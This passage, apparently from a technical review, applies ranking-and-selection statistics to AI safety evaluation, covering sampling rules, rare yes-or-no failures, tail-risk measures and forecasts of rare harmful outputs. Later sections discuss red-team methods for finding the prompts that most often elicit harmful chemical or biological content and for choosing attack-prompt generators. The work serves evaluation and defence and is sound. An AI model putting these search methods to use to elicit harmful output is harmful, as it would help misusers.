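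Branke, Chick and Schmidt (2005) compared the main approaches in *New Developments in Ranking and Selection*. They combined allocation rules (equal, 0-1, LL, OCBA and its variants) with several stopping rules, and added KN++ to represent the indifference-zone approach. They used three types of problem: slippage configurations, evenly spaced true values, and random instances of up to ten candidates with randomly drawn true values and variances. They repeated each combination 100,000 times and measured the average number of runs it needed and how closely it met the user's target.

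With a fixed budget, LL, OCBA and OCBA-EOC did best and were nearly equal, 0-1 was worse, and equal allocation was usually worst. The choice of stopping rule had a very large effect. On the slippage and evenly spaced problems, stopping when the estimated EOC fell below a target gave fewer errors for the same average number of runs than stopping at a target PCS. Stopping at a target PCS did better than using a fixed budget. This ranking held even when success was measured by PCS. An adaptive rule stops early when the results are clear and continues when they are ambiguous, while a fixed budget uses the same number of runs in both cases.

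Near-ties explain part of the EOC rule's advantage. On random instances, the two best candidates sometimes had almost the same true value, and a PCS rule without a δ then used too many runs to separate them. The EOC rule stopped once the expected loss from a wrong choice was small, and it met its target very closely on the random instances. On evenly spaced problems, it could miss the target in either direction, depending on the size of the gaps. A PGS rule sometimes did better still, even when performance was measured by EOC, but only with a suitable δ, and Branke and colleagues had no clear way to choose one.

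KN++ was competitive in a few special cases, mostly at low error rates. Its results depended strongly on δ, as in Fan and colleagues' tests. *Selecting a Selection Procedure* (Branke, Chick and Schmidt, 2007) later added structural results that suggest why some of the value-of-information and OCBA procedures behave so similarly.

Treating estimated variances as exact did no noticeable harm to the choice of which candidate to run next, but it made the stopping rule less efficient. This is probably because allocation depends only on how the candidates compare with one another, while stopping depends on the absolute size of the estimated error.

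An evaluator with a hard limit of 1,000 runs can use only half of this advantage, by stopping early when the results are clear. A team that conducts many evaluations can use all of it by pooling the budgets, so that runs saved on easy comparisons go to hard ones.

### Charging for runs as well as mistakes

The third formulation, which Chick and colleagues propose, minimises the sum of the EOC and the cost of the runs. In their example with a known standard worth zero, each run costs one unit and the noise has a standard deviation of 100,000. The best fixed plan uses 207 runs and leaves an expected loss of about 212, for a total cost of about 419. Letting the data determine when to stop lowers the total to about 195.

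The fixed plan looks poor by ordinary statistical standards, because it makes the wrong choice 39% of the time if the unknown candidate's true value is 2,000. But reducing that to 5% would take about 6,800 runs, and the wrong choice loses only 2,000. The best sequential rule requires stronger evidence to stop early than to stop late, because a mistake could still be very large after only a few runs.

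Clinical trials can sometimes measure the harm from testing and the harm from a wrong choice in the same unit. Chick and colleagues note that a trial can count the patients who get the worse treatment, during the trial and afterwards. Testing an AI agent in a sealed environment normally harms nobody, so test runs and mistakes have no such unit in common.

An evaluator who won't put a price on a missed risk can still work out what price a budget implies. Take two configurations with n runs each, and let L be the cost, in runs, of understating the risk by a full unit of probability (from 0 to 1). With the variance bound of 0.25 and the worst possible gap, the total cost is

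2n + 0.12L/√n

which is smallest when n = (0.03L)^(2/3). A plan of 200 runs each is therefore optimal if L is about 94,000, or 940 runs per percentage point. If a run costs a dollar, the plan prices one point of missed risk at $940. Many safety teams would find that absurdly low. At $1 million a point, the formula asks for about 21,000 runs of each configuration.

The calculation is a useful check on a budget that someone chose by habit, but it can't resolve a disagreement about the price. If two people's prices differ by a factor of 1,000, the budgets they want will differ by a factor of 100.

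The available sequential procedure for several candidates also needs improvement. In tests with five candidates, it had a higher total cost than a simple two-stage version at every run cost when the top candidate was also the noisiest. The top candidate is usually the noisiest in yes-or-no risk tests, because the variance p(1 − p) rises with p up to one half. An evaluator using this formulation should probably start with the two-stage version, which did reasonably well throughout.

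### Which objective suits a safety evaluator

The answer depends on what the developer does after the selection. Suppose A and B differ only in the wording of a system prompt, and the developer would respond to either by adding the same filter. Picking B instead of A would then do almost no harm. With 200 runs of each configuration, the chance of picking C, D or E is at most 1%, so the evaluator already has enough data. An evaluator who used PCS as the criterion would need about 590 runs of each to make the chance of B outranking A just as small.

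But suppose A can use a payment tool that B lacks, and the developer will fix only the selected configuration. Picking B would leave the payment tool unexamined, which could matter far more than a gap of 0.06 suggests. EOC assumes that the measured gap reflects the cost of the mistake. When it doesn't, and each configuration needs its own fix, PCS is the safer objective. (A release limit is another case where cost doesn't track the gap, since a small understatement can change the decision.)

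Under EOC, a gap of 0.20 is also exactly twice as bad as a gap of 0.10. Li and Gao describe it as a measure for risk-neutral users, but a safety evaluator may reasonably want to give large misses more weight. Squaring the gaps makes picking E about 17 times as bad as picking B, instead of about four times. By that measure, the OCBA formula does nearly six times as badly as equal allocation in the running example, while the hand-adjusted version does twice as well as equal allocation.

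A steeper loss still doesn't call for a very different plan, because the chance of missing a large gap falls much faster than the gap's square or cube grows. The most damaging gap is about 1.2 standard errors of the difference under squared loss, compared with 0.75 under linear loss. With 200 runs per configuration, that is about 6 points instead of 4. Testing is very unlikely to miss a configuration that is 25 points riskier than the rest unless it has had only a handful of runs or its risk appears only under conditions the tests don't cover. Giving every configuration at least about 25 runs therefore does more to prevent a serious miss than choosing the exact shape of the loss.

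## Selection from yes-or-no outcomes

Many risk evaluations record only whether an agent completed a task or a safeguard failed. Formulas based on the normal distribution work well for such outcomes when their probability is moderate, but badly when it is close to 0 or 1, as it is for some of the most serious failures. In the running example, a minimum of 25 runs per configuration protects against a serious miss because the riskiest configuration completes the task 30% of the time. If it did so only once in a thousand runs, 25 runs would include no completions about 97.5% of the time.

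### What changes when the outcome is 0 or 1

A yes-or-no (Bernoulli) outcome has only one unknown, the probability p of a yes, because p also determines the variance. But this means a bad estimate of p also gives a bad estimate of the variance.

The rate function, which measures how quickly unlikely averages become rarer as runs accumulate, takes the form

I(x) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

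This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an observed share x and the true probability p. Degenne uses the same quantity to express the error decay rate of a fixed allocation. For two candidates with probabilities p and q and equal runs, that rate has a simple form:

−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

For A and B this is 0.00458 per run of each, and the normal formula gives 0.00459. The two formulas differ more when the probabilities are near zero. E has a true probability of 0.05, and it completes the task six or more times in about one in 3,000 evaluations of 20 runs. A normal curve with the same mean and variance gives one in 7 million, but it overstates how often a long series of runs contains no completions.

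Zero counts, which give OCBA and Rinott's procedure a variance estimate of zero, are a bigger problem than the shape of the curve. In *Finding Feasible Systems in the Presence of a Probability Constraint*, Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues (2024) used a procedure designed for normal outcomes to decide whether an event's probability was above a limit. The true probability was 0.01, slightly above the limit, and the procedure was right about 10% of the time, against a target of 95%. It estimated the variance from the first ten runs, and the chance of seeing the event at least once in ten runs is 9.6%, so it apparently succeeded only when the event occurred in those runs.

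Averaging the runs in batches of 300 to 500 brought the procedure back to 95%. A procedure that Kim and colleagues built for yes-or-no outcomes needed no batches and, in one of the two hardest cases, took 2,215 runs, compared with 3,506 for the batched procedure. At a true probability of 0.15, batches of 32 were enough, and in one case the batched procedure took slightly fewer runs.

The usual repair for zero counts is a Beta prior. A Beta(a, b) prior acts roughly like a earlier completions and b earlier failures. After r completions in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(a + r, b + n − r), and the estimate of p is

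(a + r)/(a + b + n)

Suppose A to E are run ten times each and complete the task 0, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times. A's sample variance is then zero, so it gets no more runs. With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), A's estimate is 1/12, and the OCBA formula assigns it about 19 of the 1,000 runs, nine more than it has had. A has a 96% chance of completing the task at least once in those nine, which would raise its estimate and increase its allocation.

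A prior can distort the final pick, though, if some candidates have had few runs. Under the uniform prior, a candidate with no completions in 6 runs has an estimate of 0.125, higher than the 0.118 for a candidate with 11 completions in 100 runs. It seems safer to use the prior for allocation and give every candidate a reasonable number of runs before selecting.

### The classical procedures

Sobel and Huyett (1957), in *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations*, published tables of the number of runs that each candidate needs in a single batch. The evaluator specifies δ and a PCS, as in Bechhofer's procedure. With yes-or-no outcomes, however, the PCS depends on where the probabilities lie as well as on the gap between them. Except in very small samples, the hardest case is close to symmetrical around one half, with the top candidate at (1 + δ)/2 and every rival at (1 − δ)/2.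 The variance there is (1 − δ²)/4, so Bechhofer's formula becomes

n = h²(1 − δ²)/(2δ²)

In the running example, with a δ of 0.06, this requires about 647 runs of each configuration, two fewer than the variance bound of 0.25 gave.

An evaluator who knows that harmful completions are uncommon does not need to guard against probabilities near one half. In Sobel and Huyett's alternative, the evaluator names two levels, and the guarantee applies when the top candidate's probability is at or above the higher level and every rival's is at or below the lower one. For two candidates and a 95% PCS, a δ of 0.05 takes 541 runs of each. Levels of 0.95 and 0.90 take only 149, and so do levels of 0.10 and 0.05, because swapping "yes" and "no" leaves a two-candidate problem unchanged. The smaller number of runs is enough only if the evaluator is right about how common harmful completions are.

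Robert Bechhofer and Radhika Kulkarni later developed a procedure that can stop early without losing accuracy. It allows at most n runs per candidate and ends as soon as no rival could overtake the leader, even if all the rival's remaining runs succeeded. The next run goes to the candidate with the fewest failures so far. Kulkarni and Jennison (1986) explain in *Optimal Properties of the Bechhofer-Kulkarni Bernoulli Selection Procedure* that the PCS is the same as with exactly n runs of every candidate, because the procedure skips only runs that could not change the result. Bechhofer (1985), in *An optimal sequential procedure for selecting the best bernoulli process*, suggested using it to choose between suppliers by their share of sound items.

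The number of runs saved depends on how common successes are. With a maximum of 200 runs per configuration, A finishes its 200 runs with about 60 completions. B can no longer catch up after about 184 runs, C after 175, D after 159 and E after 147. The total is roughly 866 runs instead of 1,000, with the same 91% PCS.

If completions are rare, a rival with runs left could nearly always catch up, so every rival needs almost all of its n runs. The leader can still stop once it has passed the rivals' final totals. With five candidates, one of them twice as risky as each of the others, stopping it then saves at most about a tenth of the runs on average. Kulkarni and Jennison found a different procedure for three or more candidates that minimises the average total number of runs when all the probabilities are small, but the same limit applies to it.

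Some older adaptive rules handle rare events much worse. Under "play the winner", the evaluator tests a candidate until it fails, then moves to the next. Schriever pointed out in the late 1970s that one such rule needs very large samples when success probabilities are small and never stops if they are all zero. Schriever's version limits the number of runs. An evaluator who hopes to find no harmful behavior should check for such a limit before using any rule of this type.

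### Differences, ratios and odds

With a δ of 0.01, the gap between 0.51 and 0.50 counts the same as the gap between 0.011 and 0.001, although for many risk questions the second matters more because one probability is 11 times the other. Wieland and Nelson (2004), in *An Odds-Ratio Indifference-Zone Selection Procedure for Bernoulli Populations*, therefore define the indifference zone by odds, p/(1 − p). Their guarantee applies when the top candidate's odds are at least θ times those of every other candidate. A third option is to use relative risk, the ratio of the two probabilities.

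| True probabilities | Difference | Relative risk | Odds ratio | Runs of each for a 95% PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | about 13,500 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 | about 800 |
| 0.011 and 0.001 | 0.01 | 11 | 11.1 | about 320 |
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 2 | 2.00 | about 8,100 |

The odds ratio also leads to an unusually simple procedure for two candidates. The evaluator runs them in pairs and keeps track of the lead in completions. The lead changes only when one candidate completes the task and the other doesn't. If the true probabilities are p and q, it moves towards the first candidate with probability p(1 − q) and towards the second with probability q(1 − p). The ratio of these two numbers is exactly the odds ratio. Stopping when the lead reaches H in either direction is then the classic gambler's ruin problem, and the chance of a wrong pick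 at an odds ratio of θ is

1/(1 + θ^H)

The evaluator needs no variance estimate, first batch or normal approximation. The odds ratio of A to B is about 1.36. With θ set at 1.35 and an error level of 5%, H is 10, and separating A from B takes about 152 runs of each on average, compared with about 295 in a single batch.

Wieland and Nelson's own procedure narrows the limits as runs accumulate. They showed that, with two candidates, it needs fewer runs than existing procedures. In their experiments, this also held for up to five candidates when θ was above 2, which is a rather coarse zone for configurations as similar as A and B.

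The choice of scale depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The difference in failure probability is the right measure if the same number of people will use each configuration and every failure does similar harm, because multiplying it by the number of uses gives the number of extra failures. Relative risk suits rare failures when nobody knows how many uses there will be, since a developer can act on "twice as likely to leak data" without that number. The odds ratio is nearly the same as relative risk at low probabilities. A threshold on the odds ratio, unlike one on relative risk, is equally strict whether the evaluator counts the times a safeguard failed or the times it held.

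The odds ratio can mislead when probabilities are close to 1. An agent that completes a harmful task 99% of the time has about twice the odds of one that completes it 98% of the time, but a misuser would hardly notice the difference. One failure in a million and two in a million are also far apart by both kinds of ratio, and distinguishing them would take about 8 million runs of each. An evaluator who uses a ratio should also state a probability below which differences no longer matter.

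### Failures too rare to see

A failure with probability 0.001 per run has about an 82% chance of never appearing in 200 runs, since 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. Observing no failures in 200 runs rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above about 1.5%.

Suppose one of five configurations fails with probability 0.002 and the other four with probability 0.001. With 200 runs of each, there is a 30% chance of seeing no failures at all. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, the PCS is about 30%, compared with 20% for picking a configuration without testing. No allocation rule can improve this much, because so few failures provide almost no information about which configurations need more runs.

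Separating 0.002 from 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about

1.645² × (0.001996 + 0.000999)/0.001² ≈ 8,100

runs of each, where 1.645 is the normal value for a 5% error. The evaluator would then expect about 16 failures from one candidate and 8 from the other. These counts are what matter. If both probabilities were ten times smaller, the same counts would take 81,000 runs of each. Pairwise testing with a θ of 2 stops at a lead of five failures, which takes about 4,700 runs of each on average. If the two candidates were in fact equal at 0.001, it would take about 12,500. Larger ratios are much easier to detect, and fewer than 400 runs of each are enough to separate 0.01 from 0.001.

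All these figures assume perfect scoring, as Sobel and Huyett state for their tables. In AI evaluation, another model often does the scoring. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, the observed rates become about 0.012 and 0.011, and separating them takes about 63,000 runs per configuration instead of 8,100. If the scorer also raises more false alarms for one configuration than for another, extra runs will only make the wrong answer look more certain. For rare failures, having a person check every flagged run is probably a better use of money than buying more runs, and it is cheap because there are few flags to check.

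Rare events do simplify the mathematics. The number of failures in a long series of runs closely follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count. Paulson, in *Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1967), had already used the Poisson distribution in another way, by drawing the number of runs at each stage from it. Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events*, use the approximation to speed up Track-and-Stop, the fixed-confidence algorithm that recalculates the best allocation after every batch. For yes-or-no outcomes, their approximation replaces the divergence between p and q with

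p ln(p/q) + q − p

For 0.001 and 0.002, the approximation is within 0.2% of the exact value. In the first of four tests, with three candidates and a 1% error level, using it cut computing time from 620 seconds to 52 and raised the average number of runs from 0.93 million to 0.98 million. Across all four tests, the approximate version was at least six times faster and took 1% to 13% more runs.

The theory assumes that rewards grow as they become less likely, so that the candidates' average rewards stay comparable. This makes sense in online advertising, the main application Bhattacharjee and colleagues have in mind, where a rare sale may bring a large profit. The assumption is also harmless in a yes-or-no risk test if all the candidates fail at similar rates, because multiplying every outcome by the same number leaves their order unchanged. But if one candidate fails once in 10,000 runs and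 another fails once in 100, the assumption holds only if the first candidate's failures are about 100 times as bad. The evaluator would then have to score severity and know an upper limit for it in advance.

The algorithm is also poorly suited to most AI evaluations because it saves time calculating the allocation but uses slightly more runs. At the 426,000 tokens per attempt that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for coding agents, the 50,000 extra runs in the first test would use about 21 billion tokens to save less than ten minutes of calculation. An evaluator would benefit more from knowing that, under the best allocation, each candidate outside the top two needs only enough runs to produce a handful of non-zero results, however rare those are. A method that needed fewer runs would have to use more than yes-or-no outcomes, for example by extrapolating from graded scores to failures that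 have not yet occurred.

### Prompts as candidates

An evaluator can also divide runs among the prompts of a single test. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt as a candidate with its own pass rate, where a pass might be a completed task or a refusal of a harmful request. The main goal is to find how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold ν. This differs from finding the worst prompt, but in both cases the evaluator must decide which prompt to run next. The paper extends a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues.

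Each prompt's pass rate has a Beta prior, updated as described above. Let γ be the current probability that a prompt's pass rate is below ν. If the prompts are independent, the variance of the number of prompts with pass rates above ν is the sum of γ(1 − γ) over all prompts. A new run changes only one term of that sum, so the rule calculates how much one more run of each prompt is expected to reduce its term, then runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction.

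With a uniform prior and a threshold of 0.5, an untested prompt has a γ of 0.5 and contributes 0.25 to the variance. One run moves γ to 0.25 or 0.75, which reduces the contribution by 0.0625, to 0.1875. Another run would reduce the variance by 0.024 for a prompt that has passed two of four runs, but by only 0.004 for one that has passed all three of its runs. The rule therefore starts with untested prompts and then concentrates on those near the threshold.

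Kher and colleagues tested the rule on stored results, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The agent benchmarks were ALFWorld, with 15 household tasks in a text simulation, and GAIA, with 27 questions that require web searches. On these two, the rule needed 43–44% fewer runs on average than equal allocation. On GAIA, it reached a target accuracy after 8 runs per question, compared with 14 for equal allocation.

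"Accuracy" here means closeness to the estimate that all the stored runs would give under the same model. After ten runs per prompt, the rule's error by this measure was about a third of the error under equal allocation. When the estimates were instead compared with a simple count of the prompts whose observed pass rate was above the threshold, the rule's error was only 2% lower than under equal allocation on ALFWorld and 10% lower on GAIA. That count is itself noisy, because it is based on 20 runs per prompt. The large reduction in the first comparison therefore shows that the rule reaches a longer evaluation's estimate sooner, which is useful for deciding when to stop, but it is weaker evidence that the rule gets closer to the true value.

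On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the rule saved no runs at a threshold of 0.95. Under a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 0.95. The model refused nearly all the prompts almost every time, so almost every prompt needed at least that many runs. At a threshold of 0.8, 13 refusals are enough. The rule could then move on to the few doubtful prompts, and it saved 54–84% of the runs at thresholds of 0.8 and below. A safety evaluator will usually want a high threshold, where adaptive allocation is least likely to help if the model behaves well.

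The rule is also a poor way to find the most dangerous prompt. Once a prompt's refusal rate is clearly below the threshold, further runs hardly reduce the variance, so the evaluator doesn't learn whether the model refuses it 40% of the time or almost never. On JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues estimated a 0.9 probability that the model refuses at least one of the harmful prompts less than 2% of the time. An evaluator looking for the most dangerous prompt should use a selection procedure with the refusal rates reversed, so that it selects the prompt with the lowest rate.

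To compare two systems, Kher and colleagues choose the prompt that most reduces the systems' combined variance and run both systems on it. They simulated 50 prompts, only ten of which separated the systems, with a budget of 25 runs per system. This method picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73.5% for equal allocation. Allocating runs separately for each system raised this to 92%, but the systems then had different numbers of runs on the same prompts, so part of any estimated difference could come from the allocation. That would matter in a published comparison of scores, but much less to an evaluator who only has to decide which system to examine first.

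## Finding the candidate with the worst tail

Recording only whether each run fails treats every failure as equally bad. If an evaluator instead scores how much harm each run does, the configuration with the worst average score may not have the worst extreme outcomes. Those outcomes often matter more for safety than the average, but they are much harder to measure because few or no runs produce them.

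### Average damage and extreme damage

Suppose two more configurations, F and G, manage simulated bank accounts, and the severity score L is the damage in dollars. For both, damage follows a Pareto distribution:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^(1/β)

Here m is the smallest possible damage, and β determines how slowly the probability of damage above x falls as x grows. For F, m is $300 and β is 0.25, so doubling x divides the probability by 16. For G, m is $150 and β is 0.5, so doubling x divides it by 4.

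Three common measures describe the tail. The tail probability is the chance that damage exceeds a threshold ν. Value-at-risk (VaR) at the 99% level is the smallest amount of damage that at most 1% of runs exceed. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 99% level is the average damage in the worst 1% of runs.

| Measure | F | G | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $400 | $300 | F |
| VaR, 90% level | $533 | $474 | F |
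| CVaR, 90% level | $711 | $949 | G |
| VaR, 99% level | $949 | $1,500 | G |
| CVaR, 99% level | $1,265 | $3,000 | G |
| Probability of more than $10,000 | 0.8 in a million | 225 in a million | G |

F does more damage on average, but G is about 280 times as likely to do more than $10,000 of damage. VaR and CVaR rank F and G differently at the 90% level because VaR doesn't measure how bad the worst 10% of runs are, so it can miss a catastrophe. For example, a configuration that does $1 million of damage in 0.5% of runs and none in the rest has a 99% VaR of zero and a 99% CVaR of $500,000.

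### Selecting by quantile or by conditional value-at-risk

The simplest plan under a fixed budget is to estimate the chosen measure for each candidate and pick the highest. But with 200 runs per candidate, the 99% VaR estimate depends on only the two or three largest results, and the 99% CVaR estimate is the average of the largest two.

Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, solve the fixed-confidence version, with the goal of finding the least risky candidate. For any division of the runs, they find the smallest change in the candidates' distributions that would make a different candidate the right answer. They measure the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence and weight each candidate by its share of the runs. The best shares make this smallest change as large as possible. If V is its size at those shares, any method with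 error level α needs on average at least

ln(1/(4α))/V

runs. Like Track-and-Stop, their algorithm recalculates the best shares as results arrive, and its average number of runs matches the bound as α approaches zero.

For VaR, the method needs no assumption about the distributions, because whether a candidate's VaR is above x depends only on how often its damage is at or below x, which is a yes-or-no outcome for each run. With two candidates, finding the riskiest also identifies the safest, so the bound applies directly to F and G. Telling them apart by 99% VaR with 95% confidence takes at least about 840 runs on average.

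CVaR is harder because, as Agrawal and colleagues show, any method with a guaranteed error level needs an infinite expected number of runs unless the distributions are restricted. This holds for the same reason as Glynn and Juneja's result about averages. The evaluator must therefore state an upper limit B on the average of |L|^(1+ε), for some ε above zero. For example, if the average squared damage is at most a million, the 99% CVaR cannot exceed $10,000.

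G would violate any such limit on squared damage, because its average squared damage is infinite. Agrawal and colleagues suggest estimating B from the data and adding a large margin, but they acknowledge that justifying this requires further assumptions that are just as hard to check. A rubric with a maximum score avoids the problem, because B can be set from that maximum. Finding the riskiest of several candidates still requires the limit, because without it any candidate that looks safe could have a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

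### When no run reaches the tail

After 200 runs each of F and G, there is about a 96% chance that neither has caused a loss above $10,000. Both estimated tail probabilities are then zero, and the evaluator has to guess which candidate has the worse tail. The evaluator would need about 13,300 runs of G alone to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such loss from it.

Ahn and Kim (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Ordinal Optimization*, studied how to find the candidate least likely to exceed a threshold. They proved that as the threshold rises, the best decay rate of the error probability under direct counting usually falls to zero, however well the evaluator divides the runs among candidates. The same happens when the goal is to find the riskiest candidate, because the error probability cannot fall faster than the probability that even this candidate never exceeds the threshold in its runs.

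One approach is to assume that the evaluator knows the family of distributions and to rank the candidates by the parameter that controls the far tail. For normal outcomes, that parameter is the variance. Scores with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 exceed any threshold above 60 more often than scores with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Every run helps estimate the variance, so the evaluator can rank the candidates even if no run reaches the threshold. But the ranking depends on the scores being normal in a region where the evaluator has no data.

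### Ranking by tail index

Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, replaced the known family with a weaker assumption called regular variation:

P(L > tx)/P(L > t) approaches x^(−1/β) as t grows

In words, multiplying a high enough threshold by a fixed factor always divides the tail probability by about the same amount. Pareto distributions have this property exactly, and Student's t and many others have it approximately, far enough into the tail. The number β is the tail index, and a larger β means a heavier tail. (Many authors call 1/β the tail index instead.)

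Under this assumption, ln P(L > ν)/ln ν approaches −1/β. Constants such as m matter less and less, so the candidate with the largest β eventually has the largest tail probability at every higher threshold. Three other measures then give the same order:

- Expected excess loss is the average amount by which damage exceeds ν, counting zero for runs below it. It adds up the tail probabilities beyond ν.
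- VaR is the tail probability read in reverse, from a probability to an amount.
- CVaR averages VaR over all higher levels.

The point at which G becomes riskier than F depends on the measure. It is a threshold of $600 for tail probability and $346 for expected excess loss, and a level of about 94% for VaR and 68% for CVaR.

To estimate β, Ahn and Kim choose a moderate threshold γ and average ln(L/γ) over the runs whose damage L exceeds γ. If γ is $1,000 and three runs exceed it, with damage of $1,200, $1,500 and $3,000, the logarithms are 0.18, 0.41 and 1.10, and the estimate is 0.56. This "ratio estimator" works because the logarithms are approximately exponentially distributed with mean β. Its standard error is about β/√n, where n is the number of runs above γ.

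A low threshold γ biases the estimate by including runs outside the tail, and a high one leaves too few runs. Ahn and Kim let the number of runs above γ grow in proportion to T^r, where T is the budget and r is between 1/2 and 1. With r = 0.8 and T = 1,000, this means using the top quarter of each candidate's results.

With 200 runs each of F and G and the top 50 results from each, the standard errors are about 0.035 for F and 0.071 for G. F's estimate exceeds G's only about 0.03% of the time. This comparison is far more reliable with 400 runs than the VaR comparison is with the 840 or more it needs for 95% confidence. The advantage comes entirely from the assumption about the tail, which is exactly true here because both distributions are Pareto.

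To divide the budget, Ahn and Kim apply the large-deviations approach of Glynn and Juneja to the estimated indices. If candidate i gets a share αᵢ of the runs and b is the top candidate, the probability of a wrong selection falls roughly as e^(−GT^r), where

G = min over i and x of [α_b D(x, β_b) + αᵢ D(x, βᵢ)] and D(x, β) = x/β − ln(x/β) − 1

The exponent contains T^r instead of T because only runs above γ count. For F and G, the best split gives G about 56% of the runs, but this improves the decay rate by only about 1% over an equal split.

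The full procedure, TIRO, follows the same steps as sequential OCBA, except that its target shares maximise G for the estimated tail indices and it ends by selecting the candidate with the lowest estimated index.

Ahn and Kim proved that the shares converge to the best ones. They tested TIRO on ten candidates with Pareto losses, all with an average of 1 and with tail indices from 0.225 to 0.45. A loss of more than ten times the average is about 140 times as likely for the heaviest-tailed candidate as for the lightest, but comparing averages could not separate them. The first batch had 100 runs of each candidate, and each later batch had 100 runs in total. They repeated each test 10,000 times. At every setting they tried, TIRO picked the wrong candidate less often than two existing methods, one based on counting losses above the threshold and the other on estimating VaR, and its lead grew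 with the budget.

They also changed the tenth candidate to have exactly 1.1 times the losses of the first, so that the two had the same tail index. TIRO then picked wrongly at least half the time in the long run, since the index alone can't separate them. This could easily happen in AI evaluation, where two prompts for the same agent might change the typical size of its errors but not the shape of the tail. An improved version, I-TIRO, also uses the scale. It extrapolates from a quantile that the data can support:

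P(L > ν) ≈ (1 − u) × (VaR at level u/ν)^(1/β)

With u at 0.9, the formula extrapolates beyond the 90% VaR at the estimated rate. I-TIRO's error probability kept falling despite the tie, so it is the better choice for an evaluator who doesn't know whether the indices differ.

Direct estimates are still better at moderate thresholds. For VaR and CVaR, the tail index is better in theory once 1/(1 − level) grows faster than about √T, where T is the number of runs. This suggests using the tail index for levels above roughly 97% with 1,000 runs and 99% with 10,000. For tail probability, the tail index becomes better above a threshold of about T^β, where β is the smallest index among the safest candidate's rivals. Ahn and Kim describe these boundaries as practical heuristics.

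### When the goal is the riskiest candidate

A safety evaluator can reverse the procedure by treating the candidate with the highest estimated index as the leader. The argument about the four measures and the formula for G still apply, but direct counting works at higher loss thresholds. It fails in the search for the safest candidate once the two safest both show zero extreme losses, whereas in the search for the riskiest it fails only when even the riskiest shows none. This happens at a threshold of about T^β, where β is now the largest index. For the ten Pareto candidates and 10,000 runs, the threshold at which counting fails rises from about 10 times the average loss to about 63 times.

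In the reversed search, a heavy-tailed or barely tested candidate can easily rank first by chance, because the estimator's standard error is proportional to β/√n. It seems wise to require a minimum number of runs above γ, perhaps 50, for every candidate before selecting one.

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called extreme bandits, in which the learner tries to obtain the single largest outcome. *Extreme Bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014) measures performance by extreme regret, which is the expected maximum from running only the candidate that makes it highest, minus the learner's expected maximum. With 1,000 runs of G alone, the largest loss averages about $8,400. Splitting the runs equally between F and G lowers it to about $6,000, for an extreme regret of about $2,400.

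Because a single outcome can dominate a maximum, *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) divides each candidate's results into equal batches, takes the largest result in each batch and compares candidates by a quantile of those maxima. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) also measures how often an algorithm runs the best candidate, and its tests include 20 normally distributed candidates with equal means and different variances. Ahn and Kim consider the focus on the maximum too narrow for most practical uses, but it suits a red team (testers who try to make a system fail) that wants one severe failure to show the developers. An evaluator who must report which configuration is riskiest needs a selection procedure, because extreme regret doesn't measure whether the final pick is right.

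### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A language model's risk may also be concentrated in a few of the prompts it receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of a few hundred prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt among many thousands will be. It measures each tested prompt's elicitation probability p, the probability that the model responds to the prompt with a specified harmful behavior. p is informative even if no sampled response is harmful.

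The method converts each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which has no upper limit. It assumes that, in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls linearly with ψ. It fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. If the highest p is typically one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000, the factor is 2/3, and the forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000.

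Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models, using generated prompts that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the value for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the rest must have missed by more than three on average. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

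Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises this as a proxy and offers ways to estimate the probability of any harmful response that need less computation. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test that sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

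Their compute-allocation test comes closest to ranking and selection. A red team can generate attack prompts with a cheap model or with one that costs 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, and wants to know which will produce the single most effective prompt for a fixed budget. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model picked the right one in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was the better choice more often. When the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

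That is a modest improvement for the harder cases, although many of the errors were near-ties, where the wrong choice was almost as good as the right one. The forecasts also tended to be too high, and this bias grew as they extended further. It probably favors the cheap model, whose forecast has to extend much further because the same budget pays for many more prompts.

### Where extrapolation can go wrong

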